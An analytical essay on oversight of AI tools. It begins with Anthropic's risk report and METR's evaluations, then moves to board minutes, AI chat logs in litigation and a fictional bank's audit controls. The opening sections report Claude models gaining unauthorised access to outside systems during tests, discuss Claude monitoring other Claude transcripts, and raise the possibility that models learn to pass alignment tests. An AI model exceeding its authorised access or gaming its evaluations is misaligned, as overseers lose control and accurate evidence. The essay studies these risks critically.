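Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so an AI model reviewed an argument about the danger from models like itself. Any criticisms Claude made could be useful, because people could check each one. Its approval would be worth much less, since a safe model and a dangerous one might both give it.

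An appendix to the report also covers the automated monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use its models. Automated safeguards can fail unnoticed. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. On a dashboard, such a gap could look like a period with few incidents.

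Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a clearer account of Claude's role. In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had read them, and then found a fourth incident in the missed set.

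Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The initial scan is a good safeguard to the extent that it looks for simple signs and doesn't rely on Claude to judge what another Claude model did.

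Claude's review of the flagged transcripts does depend on that judgment, and finding four known incidents again is a small test of it. A reviewer that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and one that caught 80% would find them all about 41% of the time. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude would recognise other kinds of incident.

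METR also had some help from Anthropic's products. It took no payment for an assessment that ended in October, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. It used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If Claude wrote code to calculate a trend in test scores, another analyst could rerun the calculation. Any help Claude gave in interpreting ambiguous evidence would be harder to check.

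### How independent is METR?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has only such authority over Anthropic as the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, its conflicts of interest would probably force it to withdraw.

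By the standard of SR 11-7, METR is strongest in competence and weakest in influence. A bank validator with proper standing can keep a model out of use, but METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing one. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

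Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but saying that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes too far. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticism of the *Risk Report*. A reviewer that can only publish its findings may still make it harder for a company to exaggerate its evidence.

The terms have also improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR evaluators can publish their findings without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

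Redaction became a problem in November, when METR published its most detailed work on the company. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

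METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the underlying assessment on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that this kind of reliance on opaque judgment prevents people from developing safety standards. METR's list of missing evidence at least shows readers how much they are taking on trust.

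### Does every overseer need another?

Critics of layered oversight can raise the regress objection, which is that the layers never end. If analysts must check the AI, validators the analysts, and auditors the validators, someone presumably has to check the auditors. Adding overseers will never be enough if each one deserves trust only because another vouches for it. The objection is a good one against a company that responds to every failure by requiring another sign-off.

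The argument that every overseer needs another overseer is less convincing when a check doesn't depend on reports from the people or tools below it. Suppose an investigator phones an employer named on one of Merrow's payroll payments and learns that the employer has never heard of the business that made the payment. The finding doesn't depend on the tool, the analysts or the validators being reliable. Anyone who doubts the investigator can phone the same employer, so the bank doesn't need a permanent overseer of investigators to settle the matter.

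Oversight also doesn't have to remove every error. Once two independent reviewers have reduced a tool's errors from 50 to 2, a bank could reasonably decide that a third reviewer isn't worth the salary, unless a single error could ruin the bank. If the first two share a blind spot, the bank should hire a reviewer who starts with customers' complaints rather than another who starts with the dashboard.

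Personal liability ends the chain in a different way, by making someone answer for the result. SS1/23 expects a British bank to name a senior manager responsible for its models, so committee members cannot simply pass responsibility to one another. The fines and bans on Star Entertainment's executives show that such responsibility can carry serious penalties. The threat of penalties gives people a reason to look for problems, but it does not give them better evidence. It can also lead them to produce paperwork to protect themselves, which Justice Lee gave as a reason for some of the excess in board packs.

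Outside access helps most when the outsider can choose what to examine. METR's October reviewers worked from a document that Anthropic had written, while a bank examiner can demand records that the bank would rather not show. METR's embedded team has more freedom than the reviewers had, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators or auditors. They could abandon that pledge more easily than they could ignore a law, although breaking a public pledge would embarrass them.

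None of this shows that Anthropic's safeguards would contain a more capable misaligned model. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. It is also hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests come from better behaviour or from training that taught the models to do well on the tests. Even an auditor with full access and legal powers would have these problems.

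Outcomes analysis cannot solve them, because the catastrophe in question has not happened. Even two years without one would be weak statistical evidence. If the risk were 12% a month, there would still be about a 5% chance of 24 months without a catastrophe (0.88^24). Few people would put the risk that high, but that record alone could barely rule it out, and it would mostly concern older models.

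Merrow's directors have an easier task because laundering happens often, and the police, employers and other banks sometimes discover it without the tool's help. When one of these outsiders finds a case first, the directors can check what the tool did with the same payments. A few cases that the tool had cleared would be stronger evidence against it than years of clean quarterly papers are for it.

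## Minutes, prompt logs and legal privilege

When an outside complaint makes Merrow's directors doubt their tool, someone has to record how they responded. Minutes used to be almost the only lasting record of a board meeting. A board that uses AI may also leave a recording, a transcript, several drafts, AI summaries and a log of every question its directors typed. These records could help directors prove that they used their own judgment, but people who sue the company may also obtain them.

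### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved minutes | The decision and, if well written, the questions and reasons behind it | Whether a person or a tool wrote the account |
| Recording or transcript | Who spoke, and for how long | Whether a tool suggested the questions |
| Draft minutes | What people changed before approval | Why they left the rest alone |
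| AI summary | The text available to a director | Whether she read it or the full paper |
| Prompt history | What a director asked the tool, and when | What she did with the answer |
| System log | When someone opened a file or clicked "approve" | Whether that person thought about it |

A director's prompt history can help or harm her. If she types "Which complaints does this summary leave out?" and then opens the full report, that is good evidence that she doubted the summary. If she types "Give me three tough questions for tomorrow", the history shows that the challenge recorded in the minutes came from the tool. System logs are weaker evidence of judgment, and most of the logs required by the EU's AI Act don't have to identify a reviewer.

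### The case for keeping less

Goodwin's lawyers advise boards to treat approved minutes as the only official record, and not to also keep a transcript or AI-written "super minutes" that capture nearly everything. Goodwin warns that if there are two accounts of a meeting, an opponent can argue that the company sanitised the minutes or that the real deliberation is in the longer version. AI tools also attribute remarks to the wrong person and invent content.

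Directors may speak less freely if they expect their words to be read out in court. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia's *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025) points out that directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold to test a proposal. A transcript would preserve the words without the tone, so an opponent could quote a director saying "let's just trust the tool" when everyone in the room knew she was playing devil's advocate.

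A Delaware case from March 2026 shows that a chat history can be damaging and that deleting it may not help much. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the judge, Will (2026), describes how the games company Krafton bought a studio and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. When forecasts pointed to a payment of about $192 million, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, consulted ChatGPT. It answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel, and later produced a strategy for taking control of the studio. One suggestion was to prepare "systematic materials for legal defense", including a log of all communications.

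Krafton followed most of the strategy and fired the studio's leaders, saying they planned to release a game too early. By the trial it had switched to other reasons. Will found those to be pretexts and ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive. Kim admitted deleting relevant chats, but his messages to colleagues preserved some of what ChatGPT told him. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026), the court treated the sessions as evidence of the company's true motive. The dispute was about a contract rather than board oversight, but Krafton had used AI to help build a defence, and other records showed its motive for doing so.

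### Does that leave enough evidence?

If Merrow follows Goodwin's advice, its minutes will have to provide most of the proof of oversight. Suppose the bank deletes prompts after 90 days and transcripts once the chair has signed the minutes. When the laundering comes to light two years later, only the minutes and the board pack remain. If the secretary left a director's questions about the tool out of the minutes, a reader will be unable to distinguish that director from a colleague who said nothing.

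The AICD and the Governance Institute warn that if minutes don't mention an issue, a court may doubt that the board considered it. The law firm Duane Morris reports that in *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a Delaware judge deciding whether a shareholder's claim could proceed drew inferences in the shareholder's favour from what the minutes left out. The company had already agreed that any other records the shareholder had requested either did not exist or were privileged.

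Goodwin's advice is sound for accounts of the discussion, but a board should not apply it to evidence about the tool. A transcript records what directors said, while the tool's output, its settings and the results of independent checks let somebody test whether the directors were right to trust the tool. Merrow can delete the transcript and keep those records in the committee's evidence file without creating a competing account of the meeting.

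Deleting transcripts can remove the only record of how long the committee spent on each item. The Australian statement advises against recording these times in the minutes, because time is a poor measure of quality. That is fair when one item took 20 minutes and another 30, but it is less convincing if the committee spent 40 seconds on a tool that screens a million payments, which a regulator would want to know.

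The board should follow a fixed schedule for anything it decides to delete because, as Goodwin notes, deletion soon after bad news invites the accusation that the company destroyed evidence. Deletion must also stop automatically for a legal hold, an instruction to preserve documents for a lawsuit. Suppose Merrow deletes transcripts after 30 days and on day 20 an employer threatens to sue. The bank would have to keep any relevant transcript, perhaps for years. A board should therefore not make a transcript if it would never want it read out in court.

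The company may not control every copy of a prompt log. Goodwin reports that, in copyright litigation, a court ordered a major AI provider to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order excluded business customers with enterprise agreements, which is one reason to keep directors off personal chatbot accounts. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso advise boards to settle which tools directors may use, what data they may share and how long the provider keeps it.

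### What shareholders may inspect

Shareholders in Delaware companies often use section 220 of the state's corporation law to inspect records before deciding whether to sue. Courts had gradually extended this right from formal documents to emails and texts, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). On 25 March 2025 the legislature narrowed the right to a fixed list of "books and records".

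The list of records that shareholders can inspect under Section 220, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board action, and materials given to the board in connection with its actions. Shareholders need a proper purpose, and the records must relate specifically to it. The list does not include informal email, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) concludes that the change to Section 220 favours companies with thorough, consistent board documents.

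The statute doesn't mention AI, so how it applies to AI records is partly guesswork. If Merrow circulates an AI summary with the board pack and directors act on it, shareholders can probably inspect the summary. A director's private prompt history is probably not on the statute's list of records they can inspect. It is less clear whether they can inspect a transcript, because a shareholder might argue that it is a record of board action. If the company has no minutes, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which could well be a transcript.

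To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential. But these limits apply only to inspection. Once a lawsuit begins, shareholders can seek documents through discovery like any other litigant, so the company may have to produce a prompt history that they could not inspect beforehand.

This makes the minutes more important, because they may determine whether a lawsuit gets that far. Akerman adds that a company can require shareholders to agree that everything it produces will be treated as part of any later complaint. The judge can then read the full minutes instead of only the sentence the shareholders chose to quote, which helps the company only if its records are good.

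Directors have a wider right under section 220 to examine books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to their position. A Merrow director who distrusted the quarterly paper could use this right to ask for the tool's logs.

### Heppner and Warner

A company can withhold some documents even in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. On 10 February 2026, two American federal courts reached opposite results on whether these protections covered a person's exchanges with AI.

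Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to outline a possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff (2026) held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and sending them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. If he had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege over that information too.

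Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer. Gilbarco demanded all documents about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the request. A party gives up work-product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and he reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He also found that Gilbarco had asked too late and that the material was barely relevant.

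The outcomes differ mainly because Warner was representing herself, so her exchanges reflected her own legal strategy, while Heppner had lawyers but was working without their direction. The judges also read the work-product doctrine differently. Rakoff thought it existed to protect a lawyer's thinking, while Patti relied on a civil rule that expressly covers material prepared by a party.

Neither ruling offers much protection to a director preparing for an ordinary meeting. If she asks a tool to summarise the monitoring paper, she is neither seeking legal advice nor preparing for a lawsuit. A secure company tool would keep her question more confidential but would not make it privileged. For questions that involve legal advice, Goodwin recommends that lawyers direct the use of AI and document that they did so. Rakoff left open the possibility that this would help, writing that Claude might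 "arguably" have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

Privilege also makes oversight harder to prove. If Merrow's lawyers commission a confidential review of the tool, the bank generally can't show a court the favourable parts and withhold the rest. In *Warner*, Patti let Gilbarco withhold two internal investigation reports partly because the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. Merrow should therefore test its tool routinely in the ordinary course of business, so that it can show the results to anyone, and keep privileged reviews for real legal disputes.

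### Rulings since February

Later civil decisions have mostly followed *Warner*, with limits. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided on 30 March, a Colorado court protected the AI-assisted work of another litigant without a lawyer but made him name the tool, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counted at least eight opinions in roughly four months, none of them reviewed on appeal. In one, *Tate Group*, the court protected most of a company representative's ChatGPT conversations but required the company to identify every case document it had shared with the chatbot.

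Expert witnesses get less protection. Baker Donelson reports that the court in a case against Shell ordered an expert to hand over the prompts used in her analysis, because choosing which documents to study was part of her method. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) describes a district judge's ruling that prompts used to pick an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. If Merrow hires an expert to defend its tool in court, the expert should save every prompt from the first day.

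On 2 December a Kansas judge ruled that giving an AI agent access to files counted as submitting them, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026). Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, had given an agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential documents on his computer. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive, but the judge held that he had broken a court order on confidentiality. A director who gives an agent access to a folder of board papers could likewise be submitting them, even without typing a prompt.

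### When the tool drafts the minutes

Merrow's company secretary could ask the tool to draft the audit committee's minutes. If the committee had discussed the tool, the evidence that people had overseen it would be minutes the tool had drafted.

The Australian statement identifies a bias in minutes that a model drafts from a transcript and the board papers. The model may rely on the papers and management's recommendations and leave out the directors' questions. It may also give too much weight to whoever talks most or sits nearest the microphone. Merrow's quarterly paper concludes that monitoring is effective, so the draft could easily omit one quiet question about payments below the alert threshold.

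Good minutes usually mention that directors questioned management, so a language model drafting minutes may report a question that nobody asked. This error may be harder to catch than a missing question, because the people reviewing the draft have little reason to object to a sentence that makes them all look diligent. If a recording survives, an opponent could use it to prove the sentence false and cast doubt on the rest of the minutes.

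The statement recommends that the secretary keep taking notes even when AI transcribes the meeting. The secretary should then compare the notes with the draft in both directions. For example, the notes might contain 12 important questions and the draft 10, of which nine match and one is invented. Checking the draft against the notes would reveal the invented question, but the secretary would find the three missing questions only by checking the notes against the draft.

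The secretary also has to check the decisions, votes, abstentions and figures. Directors who asked important questions should confirm the wording of their questions and the answers before the chair signs the minutes. They should do this within days, while they still remember the meeting, and before anyone sends them the tool's own summary, which could change what they remember.

A person should write any passage in the minutes about the tool from scratch. This is only a few sentences per meeting, so it takes little time. The Australian bodies go further and suggest that listed or heavily regulated companies may prefer not to use AI for draft minutes at all, which is a reasonable choice for a bank.

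The secretary's signature alone would not show that any of this happened. A short note kept with the minutes would be better:

> On 6 March I compared the AI draft with my own notes. I restored three questions it had omitted and removed one that nobody had asked. I wrote item 6, on the payment-monitoring tool, without AI. The directors who spoke on item 6 confirmed the wording.

An opponent might obtain this note and ask about the question that the secretary removed. But the note gives the reason for the correction, whereas an old draft would let the opponent's lawyers supply their own. Once the chair has signed, Merrow can delete the draft and the handwritten notes on schedule. After a year, the board could also use the checking notes to see how often the tool drops a director's question.

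### Two entries for one decision

Suppose the tool recommends leaving Merrow's alert threshold unchanged, and the audit committee disagrees. The minutes might read:

> The Committee noted the quarterly monitoring paper and the AI tool's recommendation to leave the alert threshold unchanged. After discussion, the Committee decided not to adopt the recommendation and requested a further review.

Or they might read:

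> The AI tool recommended leaving the alert threshold unchanged. Directors asked whether anyone had examined payments below the threshold without using the tool. The compliance manager said nobody had. The Committee considered the complaints from employers on page 143 of the board pack. The head of internal audit reported phoning two of these employers on 2 March. Neither recognised the business that was using its name on payroll payments. The Committee did not adopt the recommendation, because the tool had classed these payments as wages. Internal audit will examine a random sample of payments from new business accounts, without seeing the tool's scores, and report by 30 April.

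The shorter entry records people overruling an AI tool, but it is weak evidence that they considered the decision carefully. The words "noted" and "after discussion" would fit a committee that had thought hard about the threshold or one that had given it little thought. The AICD and the Governance Institute say that minutes stating the board "noted" a key risk are unlikely to persuade a court that directors engaged with it.

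The longer entry shows that directors found a gap in the evidence and received an answer unfavourable to management. It names a source outside the tool and explains why that source changed their minds. If they had accepted the recommendation, they would have needed a similar reason, such as that internal audit had already examined such a sample and found nothing suspicious. The entry still follows the advice on brevity because it doesn't name individual directors or reproduce the debate.

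A language model could have written either entry, so the longer one is valuable for what an auditor could check afterwards, such as the complaints on page 143, the bank's phone records and internal audit's instructions for the sample. The auditor could also check whether the report arrived by 30 April. If it didn't, and no director asked for it, shareholders could quote the entry to show what the committee knew.

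## A worked set of controls for one audit committee

In the committee's longer minute, internal audit agreed to examine a random sample of payments without seeing the tool's scores. Merrow Bank needs evidence like this every quarter, before anyone complains. The controls below are a constructed example with fictional results and costs, but the statistics are standard and the published guidance is real. Regulators and professional bodies recommend many of the steps, though nobody appears to have tested the whole set on a real board.

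### Mapping where the tool acts

Merrow's directors approved a tool to score payments, but its job has since grown. The committee starts by getting everything the tool now does onto one page:

| What the tool does | Who relies on it | What else could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scores payments | Analysts, who see only the alerts | Nothing yet |
| Recommends clearing alerts | Analysts | The payment history, if they read it first |
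| Re-tests cleared alerts | The compliance manager | Nothing yet |
| Drafts the quarterly paper | The audit committee | Employers' complaints, if they reach the committee |

The circularity problem is worst where the last column says "nothing yet", so the committee should spend its money there first.

*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from America's National Association of Corporate Directors, advises boards to request a map of the AI tools in use. In the association's 2025 survey, only 21% of boards had audited where their companies were using AI. The guide also warns against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. Merrow's compliance manager can draft the map, but internal audit should therefore check it against software invoices and the vendor's list of active features. Otherwise the map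 could miss an AI feature that someone switched on in a product the bank already owned.

The map should also name the people who oversee each use. When Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to hiring, they found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. At Merrow, the analysts might assume that compliance staff re-test the cleared alerts, while compliance staff assume that the tool's re-test involves a person.

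### Decisions reserved for people

The committee then lists the decisions that the tool may inform but not make, and names a person for each:

- where to set the alert threshold;
- which payments count as confirmed laundering;
- which cases go into a test;
- whether monitoring is effective;
- whether to use the tool for anything new.

A named person can still defer to the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of police in Durham, England, who kept the final decision on suspects but frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that when people rely heavily on a tool, organisations treat it as if it were making the decisions. Merrow could require the person who sets the threshold to give a written reason based on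 at least one fact from outside the tool.

That person also shouldn't manage the analysts' budget, because a lower threshold means more alerts, which take more staff to review. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and the rest from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

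### Channels that bypass the tool

Internal auditors are the obvious independent channel. George Barham of the Institute of Internal Auditors writes in the institute's *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance* that they give the governing body independent assurance about AI controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes board oversight and override controls among the subjects internal auditors could examine. At Merrow, the head of internal audit meets the committee without managers present and also reviews the committee's own use of AI. The auditors take payment data directly from the bank's ledger, because this arrangement would achieve little if their figures came from the tool's dashboard.

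Each quarter the company secretary also gives the committee 20 complaints chosen at random from the phone, email and postal logs, in the complainants' own words. Letters from regulators go to the chair in full. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends an accessible way for affected people to appeal. The bank has to accept complaints from anyone, because the employers whose names the launderers used weren't Merrow's customers and an appeal form for customers would not have helped them.

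Twice a year an auditor phones in an invented complaint and records how long it takes to reach the chair. If the bank later buys software that sorts complaints, the same test will show whether the software is stopping them from getting through. A rise in complaints while the number of alerts stays level would give directors a secondary warning sign.

### Writing down a view first

For important decisions, such as changing the threshold, directors receive the figures and complaints two days before they see the tool's recommendation. Each director emails the company secretary a few sentences giving a provisional view. The secretary then releases the recommendation, and any director who changes position explains why. Directors don't see one another's notes beforehand because, as the EDPS points out, separate assessments encourage independent thinking.

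The note should record what evidence would show that the tool was wrong and whether anyone has looked for it, which is more useful than recording how confident the director feels. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

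People may resist this step. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which people gave lower ratings to designs that made them think before accepting AI advice than to easier ones. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision only where the task is not urgent, which is true of most board decisions. The step would not stop a director from getting a provisional view from a chatbot at home.

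Suppose four directors record 48 views in a year, disagree with the tool in 10 of them, and later change eight of those 10 to match its output. The tool may have had better evidence each time, but if the directors' explanations for the changes mostly repeat its wording, the chair has good reason to discuss this with them.

### Rehearsing without the tool

The law and the bank's own policy may give people the power to switch the tool off, but people can use that power only if they can manage without the tool. They may also lose the skill to do so. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that better automated checking reduces the benefit of human checking skill, so people have less reason to maintain it. The EDPS gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an extreme case, in which the pilots relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough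 and could not respond when those systems failed.

Once a quarter, 10 Merrow analysts spend half a day on alerts without the tool's recommendations. They take 25 minutes per alert instead of the usual eight. At that speed, the team's 500 hours a quarter would cover only 1,200 of the 2,000 alerts. The committee now knows that switching off the recommendations would leave 800 alerts unread, so it can decide in advance which ones would wait, or arrange temporary staff.

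Switching off the scoring as well would leave the bank with no alerts, so it keeps a simple set of written rules in reserve. One rule might flag any new business account that pays more than 20 people in its first month. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British data-protection regulator's guidance on auditing AI, suggests having such a fallback and agreeing how long it would need to last while developers fix the problem.

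The directors also prepare for one meeting a year without AI summaries. If they can't get through the board pack, they should tell managers to shorten it.

### Three hundred payments and no misses

People tend to examine most closely the cases a tool puts in front of them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who may carefully weigh a successful candidate's application but reject another with a click because of a low score. Merrow's analysts don't see low-scoring payments at all, so the bank has to find them.

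In the next quarter, new business accounts make 60,000 payments that score below the alert threshold. Internal audit picks 300 at random and gives them to staff who cannot see the tool's scores. It mixes in some known laundering payments so the reviewers can't assume everything in the batch is clean. The reviewers set aside 30 of the 300 for investigation, and none turns out to be laundering.

This does not show that the tool missed nothing. If it missed a fraction p of the 60,000, the chance that 300 random payments include none of them is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, where n is the number of cases checked:

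highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 / n

So with 300 clean cases, the tool could still have missed about 600 laundering payments. A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to read:

| Payments reviewed, with no misses | Miss rate could still be | Missed payments among 60,000 | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,800 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 600 | 50 hours |
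| 1,000 | 0.3% | 180 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 500 hours |

If the launderers were still making 360 payments a quarter, a sample of 300 would have a 16% chance of including none of them (0.994^300). The committee may accept that for one quarter, especially if it repeats the test with new payments every quarter. But the result applies only to new business accounts, not to the other 938,000 or so payments below the threshold.

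Drug researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for this and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For Merrow, that means asking whether the reviewers would recognise laundering if they saw it.

The EDPS's checklist gives 10% of decisions as an example sampling rate. At Merrow that would be 6,000 payments and 1,000 hours of reading. A small lender with 200 decisions would check only 20, and even if all 20 were clean, its error rate could still be above 10%. The number of cases checked matters much more than the percentage, so the committee should start with the miss rate it wants to rule out and calculate the sample size from that.

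It should do this before the test. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a paper on Europe's AI Act, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that without clear standards a company can justify almost any oversight afterwards as the "best possible" option. The ICO likewise recommends documenting the sample size and acceptable error rate in a test plan.

But a strict limit can be impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses no more than 10 payments per 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases without finding a missed payment, which would take about 5,000 hours. The committee could set a looser limit or concentrate on the riskiest accounts. The EDPS recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Merrow should choose which accounts to check by facts such as the age of the account,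 not by the tool's confidence, because the tool was confident about the payments it got wrong.

Sampling also comes too late to stop the payments it examines. The EDPS adds that people whose cases nobody samples may never learn of a mistake. The test helps the bank decide whether to fix the tool, but it does not replace the analysts who review alerts before money moves.

### Twenty planted errors

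Internal audit planted the 20 known laundering payments in the batch as a seeded error test, and the reviewers found 14, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%, so the committee can't tell whether the reviewers catch about half of such errors or most of them. If they found 17 next quarter, the improvement could easily be luck. Combining four quarters with the same success rate would give 56 out of 80 and narrow the interval to about 59% to 79%.

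This result weakens the evidence from the clean sample. If the reviewers recognise only 70% of laundering payments, reading 300 payments provides about as much evidence as reading 210 without error. The tool's miss rate could then be 1.4%, or about 860 payments. If the reviewers' recognition rate is at the bottom of its interval, the miss rate could be 2.1%, or about 1,250 payments.

Two internal auditors plant the errors. They copy the patterns of cases that police, employers or other banks discovered, because cases the tool found would mostly test what it can already detect. Before the test, they give the outside auditor a sealed list of the planted errors, so nobody can later remove the ones the reviewers missed.

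The people who run the tool must not know which errors are in the batch or when the test will happen. They could warn the reviewers, and even an honest operator might adjust the tool to catch those particular payments, which would raise the score without making the bank better at finding laundering. Operators also shouldn't choose the errors, since they are likely to think of the same problems they considered when they set the tool up.

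The EDPS's checklist recommends regularly inserting simulated anomalies, but only where this does not harm people or reviewers' work, and recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. Someone has to keep the planted payments from reaching real customers or triggering a report to the police.

The bank should count false alarms too, because a reviewer who flagged every payment would find all 20 errors. Merrow's reviewers flagged 44 payments, of which 14 were planted errors and 30 were false alarms. Thirty may be acceptable for a laundering check but would be too many if each flag froze a customer's account.

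Airports have long used a similar test called threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of luggage. Screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed one, which gives them feedback that most overseers lack. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found that screeners considered one in three images unrealistic, though it concluded that this was unlikely to make the system ineffective. Unrealistic examples could matter more at Merrow. If seven of the 20 planted payments looked fake and the reviewers found all seven for that reason, they found only seven of the 13 realistic ones, or 54%.

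A seeded test also measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out. Merrow's auditors could plant payroll laundering only after employers complained about it, so the bank also needs random samples and complaints.

The committee can test itself in the same way. If the directors agree beforehand, the company secretary removes one important point from an AI summary each quarter, counts how many directors notice, and corrects the summary before they vote. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

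### What an override rate leaves out

Boards often want to know how frequently people overrule a tool, because the number is easy to collect. In the quarter when the launderers first used Merrow, the tool recommended clearing 1,700 alerts, 40 of which belonged to the scheme. Here is how three teams might have handled them:

| Team | Recommendations overruled | Scheme payments caught | Other payments reopened |
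|---|---|---|---|
| Merrow's analysts | 17 (1%) | 0 of 40 | 17 |
| A team that overrules at random | 170 (10%) | About 4 of 40 | About 166 |
| A team that reads the payment history first | 60 (3.5%) | 32 of 40 | 28 |

The team with the highest override rate is not the best, and nobody could identify the best team from the rate alone.

A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that people are afraid to disagree with it. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In Poland, some managers at public employment offices discouraged or banned staff from overriding a system that sorted jobseekers, because they feared scrutiny from above. The override rate there would have reflected this pressure more than the quality of the system.

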